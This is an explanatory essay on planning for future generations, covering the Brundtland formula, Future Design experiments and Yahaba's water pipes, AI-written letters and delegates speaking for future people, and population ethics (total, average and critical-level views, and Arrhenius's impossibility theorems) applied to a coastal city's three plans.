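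The *Brundtland formula* defines sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. A United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a Norwegian prime minister, introduced it in 1987. A limit on groundwater protects other people, so it is no more paternalistic than a rule against emptying a neighbour's well, though present residents may feel that it overrides their judgement. Future residents could complain that somebody in 2026 decided what they would need. The formula partly addresses this by protecting their *ability* to meet their needs, whatever those turn out to be.

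A planner still has to guess how large those needs will be. Suppose the coastal city's only water source is groundwater, and rain adds 40 billion litres to it each year. If each person needs 100 litres a day, the 1 million later residents under Defend would use a sustainable 36.5 billion litres a year, while the 2 million under Relocate would use 73 billion, more than the rain replaces. If each person needs only 50 litres a day, both plans are sustainable, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

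### Matching the standard to the decision

Preferences are still a good guide to bus routes and other things that later people can cheaply change. The planner should use basic needs and capabilities for a sea wall or water main that will last a century, because floods will still kill people even if they get used to them. Primary goods are a better standard for money that later residents can spend as they like, such as a compensation fund. The Brundtland formula is most useful for groundwater, soil and other resources that one generation can use up.

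The ring road is a harder case because it would create a way of life. A capability test should rule it out if people who cannot drive would be unable to reach work or a doctor, however happy the drivers are. If good buses could solve that, all three plans might pass, but predicted satisfaction should not decide among them. Present residents should debate the choice openly and record their reasons, because their grandchildren's approval will be weak evidence that they chose well.

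## Does it help if someone, or a language model, speaks as a future person?

The chair of a city council debating a sea wall can ask someone to argue as if they were alive in 2126. Several experiments suggest that this changes what present people choose, but none of them tests whether the speaker is right about what later people will want.

The best-known version is Future Design, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed in Japan. Saijo (2019), in *Future Design*, recalls proposing that some members of the present generation form a "Ministry of the Future" and negotiate with everyone else. A listener told him that the Iroquois, a group of Native American nations, had made decisions from the viewpoint of the seventh generation to come. Researchers call the people who speak as future people an *imaginary future generation*.

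### One seat in three

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 180 students at a Japanese university. Each group of three had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money. Option A paid the group 3,600 yen and Option B paid 2,700 yen, but choosing A cut both sums by 900 yen for every later group in the same chain. If the first four groups all chose A, the fifth could get at most zero yen.

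In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group drew a card with an instruction to negotiate on behalf of the people in later groups. That member's pay still came out of the group's own money. With such a spokesperson, 21 of 35 groups (60%) chose the sustainable Option B, compared with 7 of 25 groups (28%) without one.

The spokespersons seem to have persuaded other members of their groups. By the end of the discussion, 54% of those members supported Option B, compared with 28% of people in groups without a spokesperson. Not every spokesperson stayed in character, and about 30% ended up favouring Option A. Groups with a spokesperson also talked for longer, nearly six minutes on average instead of three and a half.

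The effect was largest in groups with less generous members. A questionnaire identified which students generally tried to help others as well as themselves. Among groups with at least one student who did not, 13 of the 21 with a spokesperson chose Option B, compared with none of the 9 without one. The spokesperson made little difference in groups made up entirely of generous students.

The main statistical test assumes that the 60 choices were independent, but they were not fully independent because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The pattern also appears when whole chains are compared. Every chain with a spokesperson made at least two sustainable choices out of five, while three of the five chains without a spokesperson made at most one.

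Kamijo and colleagues raise other doubts. The Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to expect, and they could see the next players in the waiting room. Also, one of the three members of each group was a spokesperson, and one spokesperson on a council of 40 might achieve much less.

Like the intergenerational goods game, this one did not test whether anyone can work out what later people want. In the three-plan example, a spokesperson would probably object to Patch, but she could not tell from her instructions whether to prefer Defend or Relocate.

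### Yahaba's water pipes

Yahaba, a town of about 28,000 people in northern Japan, was the first in the country to seriously use Future Design in its own decisions. Its waterworks opened in 1966 and are wearing out. In a 2019 article in Japan SPOTLIGHT, the town official Ritsuji Yoshioka wrote that staff asked 1,000 residents what they wanted. The 954 who answered wanted lower charges, but also safe and good-tasting water.

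The town also recruited volunteers, known as waterworks supporters, who met about once a month from 2008. They toured purification plants, tasted water and discussed how much risk they would accept. Eventually they proposed adding 200 yen to water charges, although Yoshioka notes that this would pay for only a few hundred metres of new pipe.

Yahaba began using Future Design in 2015. Over six months, about 20 residents attended five workshops, some as themselves and some as residents of 2060. Those speaking for the present wanted to attract companies to provide jobs for their own generation, while those speaking for 2060 wanted companies that would process local farm produce and help make Yahaba a healthy town. The waterworks supporters later played residents of 2060 too, and discussed how to pay for replacing the pipes every 70 years. They again proposed higher charges, and in 2018 the town,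 its council and its residents agreed on an increase.

The supporters first proposed an increase in the 2011 financial year, about four years before anyone in Yahaba pretended to live in 2060, according to a case study on the Japanese interior ministry's website by Ichioka (2026), *「将来世代に配慮したまちづくり」を行うためのフューチャー・デザインの活用*. Much of the credit for the increase may therefore belong to good information and years of discussion rather than to Future Design. According to Yoshioka, Future Design mainly lengthened the time scale and led people to raise matters they had not mentioned before, such as repairs to the roads above the pipes. Nobody compared Yahaba with a similar town that held ordinary workshops, and both accounts rely on officials who helped run the project.

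The town used the method again for its general plan in 2019. Twenty-five residents spent two of six workshops on the town's present needs and its history, partly so they could air their own concerns before imagining the future. They then made 110 recommendations to the people of 2019. After setting aside those that were too detailed, impractical or dependent on outside events, the town adopted 55.

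Each group also produced its own picture of the future. Ichioka reports that officials decided not to merge them into a single vision because the pictures might depend too heavily on who happened to attend. That was sensible, and it shows that a single imagined future can establish little.

One recommendation concerned a declining hot-spring resort that some people expected the town to scale down or close. Workshop participants said future residents in particular would need it, and the plan now promotes the whole surrounding area. Future residents may be grateful, but the participants lived in 2019 and may simply have been fond of the hot spring themselves.

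### Results elsewhere

Imagining the future can also change people's answers when they are alone. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online survey of 950 people in Taiwan. About half of them first imagined taking a time machine to 2050 and wrote about what they found. They were then 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose a carbon tax over no tax, although each tax on offer would raise electricity bills by NT$11,000 per person per year.

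However, before these respondents chose, the researchers told them that they now represented future generations and that present emissions affect the future climate. Some may have picked the tax because it seemed the expected answer, and nobody had to pay it.

Kuo and colleagues review earlier studies, many of which found similar effects. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021), Shahen, Kotani and Saijo had people play a version of the money game alone. Players imagined belonging to the next generation and said what they wanted from the present one, before choosing from their own position. According to the review, this made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. A large survey also found that people were more willing to accept higher water charges after taking a future person's perspective, especially if they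 were pessimistic about the future.

But the method sometimes fails. In Bangladesh, it had little effect on people in cities, though it had a significant effect on people in rural areas. In another study, imagining a future generation did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

Social pressure may explain some of the successes. Another article in Japan SPOTLIGHT describes an experiment in which one of two policies won 87.7% support in groups with an imaginary future generation. According to the article, people who had first chosen the other policy may have given in to the rest of their group. This matters a great deal if a planner is meant to find out what people think after careful reflection, though it may not matter to a council that wants a particular result.

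### Letters from 2050

A language model can play a future person for thousands of people at once. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes how parents in the United States respond to climate change. Each parent read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Some read a formal report. Others read a letter GPT-4 had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. The rest gave their child's name, age, gender and location, and received a letter in the voice of that child as an adult.

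The report contained the same two scenarios, so the comparison tests the effect of the voice rather than the information. Both kinds of letter increased empathy for people living in 2050. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies, which changed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Using the parent's own child worked no better than using a stranger.

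Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. Letter readers were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to do so, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 10, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The letters may also have had an unwanted effect. Parents who read them rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

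Another problem is that the analysis probably excluded a larger share of letter readers than report readers. After removing suspected bots and people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 2,422 parents. They analysed only the 1,654 who had opened both scenarios, as they had said in advance they would. This left 659 parents in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the original groups were about equal in size, the analysis included roughly 80% of report readers and about 60% of letter readers.

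Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropping people afterwards can make them differ again. If parents who disliked the letters gave up sooner, those who remained were unusually receptive, and the gain in empathy may be exaggerated. The results are also weak evidence of what would happen if a city sent such letters to everyone, since many residents would not finish them.

Writing a letter may work better than reading one. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a trial across 63 countries in which some participants imagined a young child who would be an adult in about 2055, and wrote to that child about what they had done, and hoped to do, to leave a habitable planet. Powdthavee and colleagues cite this task as one of the trial's most effective ways to increase support for climate policy. A writer has to think of their own reasons, as Kamijo's spokespersons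 did, while a reader can skim the letter.

Public bodies have begun to use invented future people too. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword in the voice of Ameerah, a 10-year-old living in 2050. She thanks the people of the 2020s for clean air and for taking difficult decisions. The commissioner, Derek Walker, says people can truly understand the future only by imagining themselves looking back from it.

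Ameerah is a vivid reminder that somebody will live with today's decisions. But the office that invented her decided what she says, and her foreword contains no complaints. The coastal city could write an equally grateful letter from a child under Defend, Relocate or Patch, so the letter would not help it choose between them.

### Models as delegates

Some researchers want language models to take part in discussions, not just write letters. Citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen members of the public study an issue and make recommendations, are too small to include every point of view. In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri uses data from real assemblies to build models that reason as particular participants did. Veri wants to find out whether such models can supply perspectives that an assembly lacks, and where they fail.

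This approach is more promising for future people than it may first appear, because it represents arguments instead of particular people. A model could argue that a city should not sell the land it needs to raise its sea wall, and the argument would be just as good or bad whoever made it. But Veri starts from arguments that real participants made, which a model that claims to reason as people will in 2126 does not have.

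Other systems represent living individuals. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI delegate. The delegate interviews the user, keeps notes on their views and joins online discussions when they are away. It also writes an opinion for them and ranks proposed statements. The site combines all the rankings to find a statement that the group can accept. Users can inspect and change anything their delegate has written.

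The delegates tended to sound alike even when they had a real user to learn from. Opinions they wrote from their notes alone were more similar to each other than those they wrote after an interview on the topic, although only 33 opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own tendencies were replacing the information they had about their users.

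Users seldom corrected their delegates. Only 8 of the 91 people whose delegates ran on the site's own system ever revised an opinion. Low and Duys warn in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that if people never return to correct a delegate, it comes to reflect the company that built the underlying model. They also acknowledge that knowing what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for them.

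A language model acting as a delegate for a resident of 2126 would draw only on its own tendencies and whatever its designers put in the prompt, because the resident could not be interviewed or correct it.

### Nobody to check the answer

Suppose a model plays a resident of 2126 who is glad that the city chose Relocate. To check whether this is realistic, researchers would need to ask the resident herself, but she does not exist yet, and if the city chooses Defend, she never will. Even in 2126, researchers could only survey people living under the plan the city chose, and their answers would come too late to affect the choice.

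A similar problem arises with living people. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out that nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy a government did not adopt, so the usual tests of predictive accuracy do not work. They argue that validation separates a useful simulation from a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random.

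Language models also learn from text that people have already written. That text includes climate projections and novels set in the 22nd century, so a model can give a detailed account of life in 2126, but the details come from people who were guessing. A more capable model might combine the guesses better and notice more of their consequences, but it would still have no testimony from future people.

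Researchers could partly test whether a language model can speak for future people by training one only on text from before 1926, having it speak for people in 2026, and comparing its answers with modern surveys. Good results would give some reason for confidence, particularly on basic needs, but they would not show that the next century will be as predictable as the last one.

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes more than a year of work with a university's emergency team to build a simulation of a graduation ceremony with up to 13,000 software agents. The planners did not trust the simulation at first, but came to trust it because the researchers started with situations that the team could check against real events. The team then used it to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, but not to forecast what would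 happen in an emergency.

The coastal city could use a simulation this way to rehearse a flood evacuation, because it can compare the results with past floods and drills. It has nothing similar to compare with a simulation of what people in 2126 will value.

There is also evidence that simulated societies are too pleasant. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight language models produce group chats among characters with different social roles, and compared them with human conversations. The simulated chats were more positive and repetitive, and stayed closer to the first topic raised. Models designed to reason before answering produced somewhat more varied chats, though still less varied than people's. Newer models may do better.

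The characters' jobs were also unrepresentative. About 40% of the world's workers are in farming, forestry, fishing or elementary occupations, which include many kinds of manual labour, but at most 6.4% of the characters the models invented had such jobs. Professionals make up about 10% of the world's workers but were 27% to 62% of the characters, depending on the model. Bian and colleagues link this to books, which mention high-status jobs far more often. They link the cheerful tone to the human ratings that developers use in training.

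A city can use census data to correct the mix of jobs among simulated present-day residents, as planners did for Beijing, but a future population has no census. The agreeable tone could be worse for planning, because a sea wall leaves some people worse off. A simulated council of 2126 might calmly agree to share the cost of repairs when the real one would be fighting over which district to abandon.

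### Simulation without consent

Luo and colleagues propose three conditions for using simulations in policy. Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, and they should not simulate people without their participation. They should also hold someone accountable for each important decision, such as commissioning the simulation and choosing its scenarios.

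Under the participation condition, the people affected should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about how they behave. They should also compare the results with their own experience and have a formal opportunity to challenge them before anyone makes a recommendation. Luo and colleagues do not think it is enough to show people the finished results and ask for comments.

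Future people cannot do any of this, so the condition, read strictly, would forbid a city from simulating them at all. That seems too strong for estimates of how much water they will drink, because a planner without those estimates would serve them worse. The condition is much more persuasive as a limit on simulating their opinions. Luo and colleagues worry that simulations can turn political questions into technical ones and replace public debate. A simulated majority of future residents in favour of Relocate would do that, because it would look like a vote although nobody had voted.

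Luo and colleagues recommend that if a government cannot validate a simulation of a marginalised group with the people concerned, it should restrict the simulation to groups for which it can, and state prominently in the official record whom it leaves out. A city could apply the same rule to future people by recording that nobody from 2126 took part and that no one has tested the model's account of their values. The city can also meet the accountability condition in full, because the people who write the prompts are alive now.

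A city can still use an imaginary resident to make its own people think. A model or councillor playing a resident of 2126 might ask who will pay to raise the wall once the sea has risen past the height it was designed for. Engineers and accountants can investigate that question without deciding whether the character is realistic. If the character instead says that people in 2126 would prefer a smaller city with better lives to a larger one with worse lives, the engineers and accountants have nothing to investigate. Councillors can debate the reasons for that view, but the planner should not record it as a preference of future people.

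## How should a planner compare futures with different people, or different numbers of people?

To choose between a smaller city with better lives and a larger one with worse lives, a planner needs a rule for scoring them. Philosophers call a rule that ranks outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist a population axiology. An obvious first rule, "harm no future person", forbids very little because of the non-identity problem.

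### A policy that is worse for nobody

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a community that can deplete or conserve certain resources. If it chooses Depletion, quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than under Conservation. It will then be much lower for many centuries, because people will have to find substitutes for the depleted resources. Most people who consider the case think this later loss is a reason against Depletion, but it is hard to say whom the policy is bad for.

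Like a climate target, the choice between Depletion and Conservation affects which people are born, and the share of people who owe their existence to it grows with time. Parfit thinks that after a century or two, nobody in the community would have been born under both policies. To make this plausible, he asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Depletion benefits people in the first two centuries. People in the poorer centuries that follow still have lives worth living and would never have existed under Conservation, so Depletion is not worse for them. Depletion is therefore worse for nobody who ever lives.

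Much the same is true of Patch, since none of its later residents would exist under another plan. "Harm no future person" therefore gives the council no reason to reject Patch, even if those residents were to live at level 1 instead of 5.

The rule still covers many smaller decisions. Parfit thinks that when nobody can predict how a choice will affect who is born, people can ignore that effect and treat the choice as a same-people choice. A contractor who pours weak concrete into the sea wall can't defend himself by saying that his delivery lorries altered the traffic and so changed who was conceived.

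### What to put in the rule's place

One reply is to compare the outcomes *impersonally*, without asking whether anyone in particular is worse off. Parfit suggests that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. On this view, the planner should replace "harm no future person" with "do not bring about worse lives when better ones were possible". Under this rule, Depletion is wrong if the two populations are the same size. The rule can't rank Defend, Relocate and Patch, which lead to different numbers of people. Parfit called the wider principle that would rank them Theory X, but he did not find it.

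An impersonal planner also has to decide whether identity matters. Parfit imagines two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. Each would prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. One treats women during pregnancy, so the same children are born without the disability. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, though he knows people who disagree. If they are right, harm to people who will exist anyway should get extra weight. In the three-plan example, only the present residents will exist whichever plan is chosen, so extra weight would favour Patch.

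Most people seem to care about impersonal harm in Depletion, though some find the idea hard to understand. *Affecting future individuals* reports an objection from the philosopher Bennett, who asks whether we really care about a harm that harms no one. But giving up the judgement most people make about Depletion is worse than accepting an unfamiliar kind of harm.

Another reply is that the people of the poorer centuries perhaps have a *right* to opportunities as good as those of earlier generations. No one could have fulfilled this right, because these people could not have existed with better opportunities, but it may still be wrong to create people whose rights nobody can fulfil. Parfit answers with the case of a man whose mother was 14 when he was born. His early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive, and he wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage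 pregnancies. He could waive his right to a better start. Parfit admits that not everyone would, so rights may provide some objection to Depletion.

Rights provide no objection in a milder version of the case, where people in the later centuries are still much better off than people today. It is hard to believe that those later people have a right to be richer still.

A planner can apply the rights reply by using a welfare *threshold*. A plan then counts as harming anyone it leaves below the threshold, whatever would have happened otherwise. With a threshold of 4.5, "harm no future person" rules out Relocate, under which later residents live at level 4. With a threshold of 5.5, it also rules out Patch. However, somebody has to choose the threshold, and a plan under which no one is born always satisfies the rule. Neither threshold gives the planner a reason to prefer lives at level 8 to lives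 at level 6.

Finally, some writers accept that Depletion wrongs no one and that there is no objection to it. They leave the rule unchanged, so it permits almost any long-term decline. Parfit finds this very implausible. It would be a bad default for an AI planner, which could let conditions worsen for centuries without penalty as long as life remained barely worth living.

### Four scores for the same plans

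Most axiologies score each future by the welfare of the people in it. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, give a general formula that covers many of them. Without its adjustments for inequality, it is

W = g(n) × (average welfare − a)

Here n is the number of people and g(n) sets how much that number matters. The critical level a is the welfare level above which an added life makes the outcome better. Different choices of g and a produce three well-known views:

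- The *total view* sets g(n) = n and a = 0, so W is everyone's welfare added up, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- The *average view* sets g(n) = 1 and a = 0, so W = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.
- The *critical-level view* sets g(n) = n and a above zero, so W = (x₁ − a) + (x₂ − a) + … + (xₙ − a).

The *narrow person-affecting view* also adds up welfare, but only for people who will exist whichever plan the city chooses, so it does not fit the formula. If there are k such people, W = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ.

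The table applies each view to both generations in the three-plan example, without discounting. The critical level is 2, and every score except the averages is in millions.

| View | Defend | Relocate | Patch | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 | 13 | 9.5 | Relocate |
| Average | 6 | 4.33 | 6.33 | Patch |
| Critical-level | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | Defend |
| Narrow person-affecting | 6 | 5 | 7 | Patch |

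Relocate has a total of 13 million across 3 million people, so its average is 4.33. Subtracting 2 per person from the total gives a critical-level score of 7 million.

The ranking also depends on the details of each view. Relocate is best if the critical level is below 1, Defend if it is between 1 and 5, and Patch if it is above 5. The average here covers everyone in both generations. If the planner averaged each generation separately, Defend and Patch would tie.

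### Adding welfare up

The total view counts a good life as good however many other people there are. If a life at level 4 is worth living, it seems odd to say that 2 million such lives are no better than 1 million. The view is also convenient, because lives that a plan does not affect add the same amount to every score, so the planner can leave them out.

But the total view leads to what Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Suppose the higher ground had room for 100 million later residents at a level of 0.2. The total would be 5 million for the present generation plus 20 million for the later one, nearly twice the score of any plan in the table. Parfit imagined such lives as having few pleasures beyond potatoes and Muzak. A human planner would be unlikely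 to propose such a city, but a system that searches trillions of plans for the highest total might well find it.

A city could also gradually reach a very large population with lives barely worth living. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius describes a series of populations, each slightly worse off and much larger than the one before, ending with one whose lives are barely worth living. Someone who thinks that a large enough gain in numbers always makes up for a slight loss of welfare must approve every step, and so must conclude that the last population is better than the first. A council that lets developers add one more floor to every block each decade could approve a similar series without ever voting on the final result.

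### Averaging it

The average view avoids this, because adding lives at 0.2 lowers the average. It fits the common thought that a country does well when its people live well, regardless of how many there are.

However, the average view implies what Arrhenius calls the *sadistic conclusion*, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than people whose lives are worth living. Take 1 million people at level 6. Adding another million at level 1 lowers the average to 3.5. Adding 100,000 people in torment at level −10 lowers it only to about 4.5, so the second addition is better on the average view. This seems much worse than the repugnant conclusion, since nobody in the crowded city has a life that is bad for them.

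The average also depends on people whom no plan can affect. Suppose 10 million earlier residents, now dead, had lives that averaged 1. If the planner includes them, the averages become 1.83 for Defend, 1.77 for Relocate and 1.70 for Patch, and Defend replaces Patch as the best plan. If their lives averaged 6, Patch would still be best, so a new estimate of how well past residents lived could change whether the city builds a sea wall.

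### Setting a bar

With a critical level, adding people improves the outcome only if their wellbeing is above that level. The planner can still ignore the dead, and it has no reason to fill the higher ground with 100 million people at 0.2. But it will accept a vast population just above the critical level, so the level has to be high enough to make such a future tolerable.

A higher critical level makes the sadistic conclusion worse. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius, 1999) gives an example with a critical level of 10. Adding ten people at level 5 changes the score by 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while adding one person at level −10 changes it by −10 − 10 = −20. On this view, adding one person with a terrible life is therefore better than adding ten people who are glad to be alive.

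The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a score that behaves almost like the total for small populations and almost like the average for large ones, but it also implies the sadistic conclusion. Some views that give weight to people's rank avoid the repugnant conclusion, but according to Arrhenius and colleagues they can recommend taking from the worst off to give to the best off.

### Counting only people who will exist anyway

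The narrow person-affecting view rests on the attractive idea that morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people. Couples who decide not to have children do not seem to wrong the children they might have had. The view also gives no reason to fill a city just to increase total happiness.

Its results over a century are alarming. If the later residents under Patch had lives that were bad for them, at −5 instead of 5, the view would still choose Patch because present people like it best. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* examines a related view that even forbids creating people if those who exist anyway could be best off only without them.

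Many people would repair the view by adding the *asymmetry*, the principle that the suffering in a bad life is a reason not to create it, but the happiness in a good life is no reason to create it. With later residents at −5, Patch would score 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, below Defend's 6. With the original figures, all later lives are good and add nothing to the score, so Patch still scores higher.

The asymmetry is hard to justify, since it is unclear why a possible person's misery should count and her happiness should not. In any real city some children will have terrible lives, and if the planner simply adds up the bad lives, with nothing for the good ones, it would prefer that the later generation never exist. Arrhenius and colleagues cite a survey in which only a minority of respondents accepted the asymmetry. Philosophers are still working on it, and Jacob Nebel gave the 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture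 on its puzzles.

Policymakers often act on a simpler idea, which the philosopher John Broome calls the *intuition of neutrality*: adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Arrhenius and colleagues argue that it cannot be right. Suppose a city could add a million people at level 1 or a million different people at level 8, with no effect on anyone else. If each addition is neutral, both resulting cities are exactly as good as the original, and therefore as good as each other. But the city with the people at level 8 is plainly better. Arrhenius and colleagues add that the intuition fails even if some populations cannot be fully compared.

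### Arrhenius's theorem

It would be natural to hope that a cleverer formula could avoid all these results. Gustaf Arrhenius has developed a series of theorems to show that none can. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives shorter proofs of six of them, and corrects a mistake in the sixth that slightly weakens its result. The second is the easiest to follow. It uses four conditions, which Eckersley also presents as a problem for AI objectives:

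- *Quality*: at least one population in which everyone has the same excellent life is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, however large.
- *Dominance addition*: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make the outcome worse.
- *Inequality aversion*: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of worse-off people such that bringing everyone to a level in between does not make the outcome worse, even if that level is only just above the lower one.
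- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

The proof also assumes that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

The quality condition might pick out a population of 1 million people at level 100, on a scale where a life at level 3 is barely worth living.

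| World | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 |
| B | 1 million at 101, and 200 million at 1 |
| C | 201 million at 2 |
| D | 201 million at 3 |

B is at least as good as A by dominance addition, because the original million gain a little and the newcomers have lives worth living. C is at least as good as B by inequality aversion, because the best-off million lose 99 points each and the other 200 million gain one point each. Inequality aversion implies only that some number of gainers is large enough, and this example assumes that 200 million is. D is better than C by egalitarian dominance, because everyone moves from 2 to 3.

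So D is better than A. But everyone in D has a life barely worth living, and the quality condition requires A to be at least as good as any such population. No ranking can therefore satisfy all four conditions.

Each view avoids the conflict by violating a condition. The total view violates the quality condition. The average view violates dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 in A to about 1.5 in B. A critical-level view also violates dominance addition if the level is above 1, because each added person then lowers the score. The narrow person-affecting view does not provide a fixed ranking, because the people it counts depend on which plans are available, so adding a new option could change how it ranks the old ones.

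Inequality aversion may be the easiest condition to question. Thomas notes that it gets some of its plausibility from the assumption that a series of small steps, each worth no more than a gram of chocolate, connects any two welfare levels. If losing something like deep friendship mattered infinitely more than any number of small gains, the step from B to C would fail. But a planner that accepted this would refuse to take even the smallest amount of friendship from one person to help any number of people who were only slightly short of it.

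Late in life, Parfit tried another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, arguing that some things are only imprecisely comparable. Neither Bach nor Einstein was clearly the greater genius, and that would still be true if Einstein had been slightly less brilliant. If a large population and a slightly better-off smaller one are only imprecisely equal, a series of such comparisons need not lead to the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius thinks this might work when each step loses some of the best things in life. He doubts that it always would, because the last population might keep those things but suffer more, and he thinks arguments that use dominance addition are harder to block.

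### Does the repugnant conclusion matter so much?

Anyone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can drop the quality condition, which removes the contradiction above. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers went part of the way, agreeing that an adequate approach to population ethics need not avoid the conclusion. The signatories included Broome, Ng, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord.

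The signatories did not all agree on why. According to *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for* (Spears 2021), a summary by one of them, some think the conclusion is true, others are unsure but would not mind much if it were, and some think it makes no sense. Readers who discussed the summary online objected that the statement contained little new argument and relied on its authors' reputations. One asked how anyone could know that 30 equally prominent people did not hold the opposite view. A defender replied that the field had spent decades building theories around a single intuition and needed to be told so.

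The complaint about authority is fair, but the statement also has arguments behind it. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears have argued that all the most common views imply some version of the conclusion once other people exist in the background. The average view does so if 100 million people already live at −10. Adding 1 million people at level 100 would raise the average to about −8.9, while adding a billion people at level 1 would raise it to zero. On the average view, adding the billion barely good lives is therefore better. If every view has this fault, it is a poor reason to choose one view over another.

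Accepting the repugnant conclusion does not remove every contradiction. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves a theorem that relies on avoiding a worse implication, the *very repugnant conclusion*. This is the claim that, for any population with excellent lives and any number of people in agony, a population made up of the people in agony and enough people with lives barely worth living would be better than the one with excellent lives. The total view implies this too. A person could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject the very repugnant one, perhaps because they think suffering matters more than happiness.

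Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that policymakers may be able to ignore the theorems because they never face unlimited populations. If the conditions apply only up to some enormous limit, such as 10⁵⁸ lives, a ranking can satisfy all of them. This avoids the logical problem but helps less in practice, because the ranking they describe works like the total view below the limit. It would still choose 100 million residents at 0.2 over Defend.

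### What changes in climate policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has said that the choice between maximising total and average wellbeing will greatly affect how society should respond to climate change. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017) tested this with Nordhaus's DICE model in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*. They used the United Nations' high, medium and low population projections, extended beyond 2100. For each projection, they found the carbon price that maximised total welfare and the one that maximised the sum of each period's average welfare, discounting later periods in both cases.

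The best carbon price in 2025 was 85% higher with the high population projection than with the low one on the total view, but only 5% higher on the average view. A larger population produces more emissions on either view, but only the total view also counts the larger number of people harmed by warming. By 2050, the gap on the total view had grown to 120%. In the model, all emissions stopped more than half a century earlier with the high projection, so the larger population ended up with less warming.

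On the total view, population growth acts like a lower discount rate because it gives later periods more weight. Scovronick and colleagues calculate that moving from the low population projection to the high one has about the same effect as cutting pure time preference from 1.5% to 0.1%. Economists have argued about that difference in rates for decades but have paid little attention to how their models value population.

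The views differ even more about which population would be best. The researchers scored each projection as a percentage of the medium one, assuming the best climate policy in every case.

| View | High population | Medium | Low population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.5% | 100% | 100.6% |
| Total | 192.3% | 100% | 40.4% |

The low projection is slightly better on the average view but a disaster on the total view. The total-view percentages also depend on the standard of living that the model sets as zero welfare. Using a critical level would shrink the gap, and a high enough level would reverse it.

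Many people recommend slower population growth as a climate policy, and *Net benefit of smaller human populations to environmental integrity and individual health* argues more broadly for smaller populations. But Scovronick and colleagues point out that a standard climate model supports that advice only if it uses something like the average view. All the leading models that search for an optimal policy use the total view, which supports the advice only if a smaller population brings large benefits that the models leave out.

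The study treats each population path as given, so climate change never affects how many children people have. It includes education's effect on births but ignores how education might also help people cope with a hotter climate. At least on the total view, education and family planning could reduce the cost of cutting emissions by more than they cost to provide, but whether fewer people would be better is a separate question.

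When the planner counts these wider benefits, the total and average views can lead to the same recommendation. Arrhenius and colleagues imagine a programme that educates girls and raises women's status in poorer countries. Women have fewer children, which counts as a loss on the total view. But the women and their families live better, and economies grow faster. If slower warming also makes a catastrophe less likely, more good lives may follow in later centuries than the programme prevents in this one. Total and average welfare would then both rise, and the planner could recommend the programme without choosing between the two views.

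The views are most likely to agree when a policy both improves lives and makes it more likely that people will be around to live them. They are least likely to agree about housing and land, where a city must often choose between more residents and more space for each. The choice between Defend, Relocate and Patch is of this kind, and no plan is best on every view.

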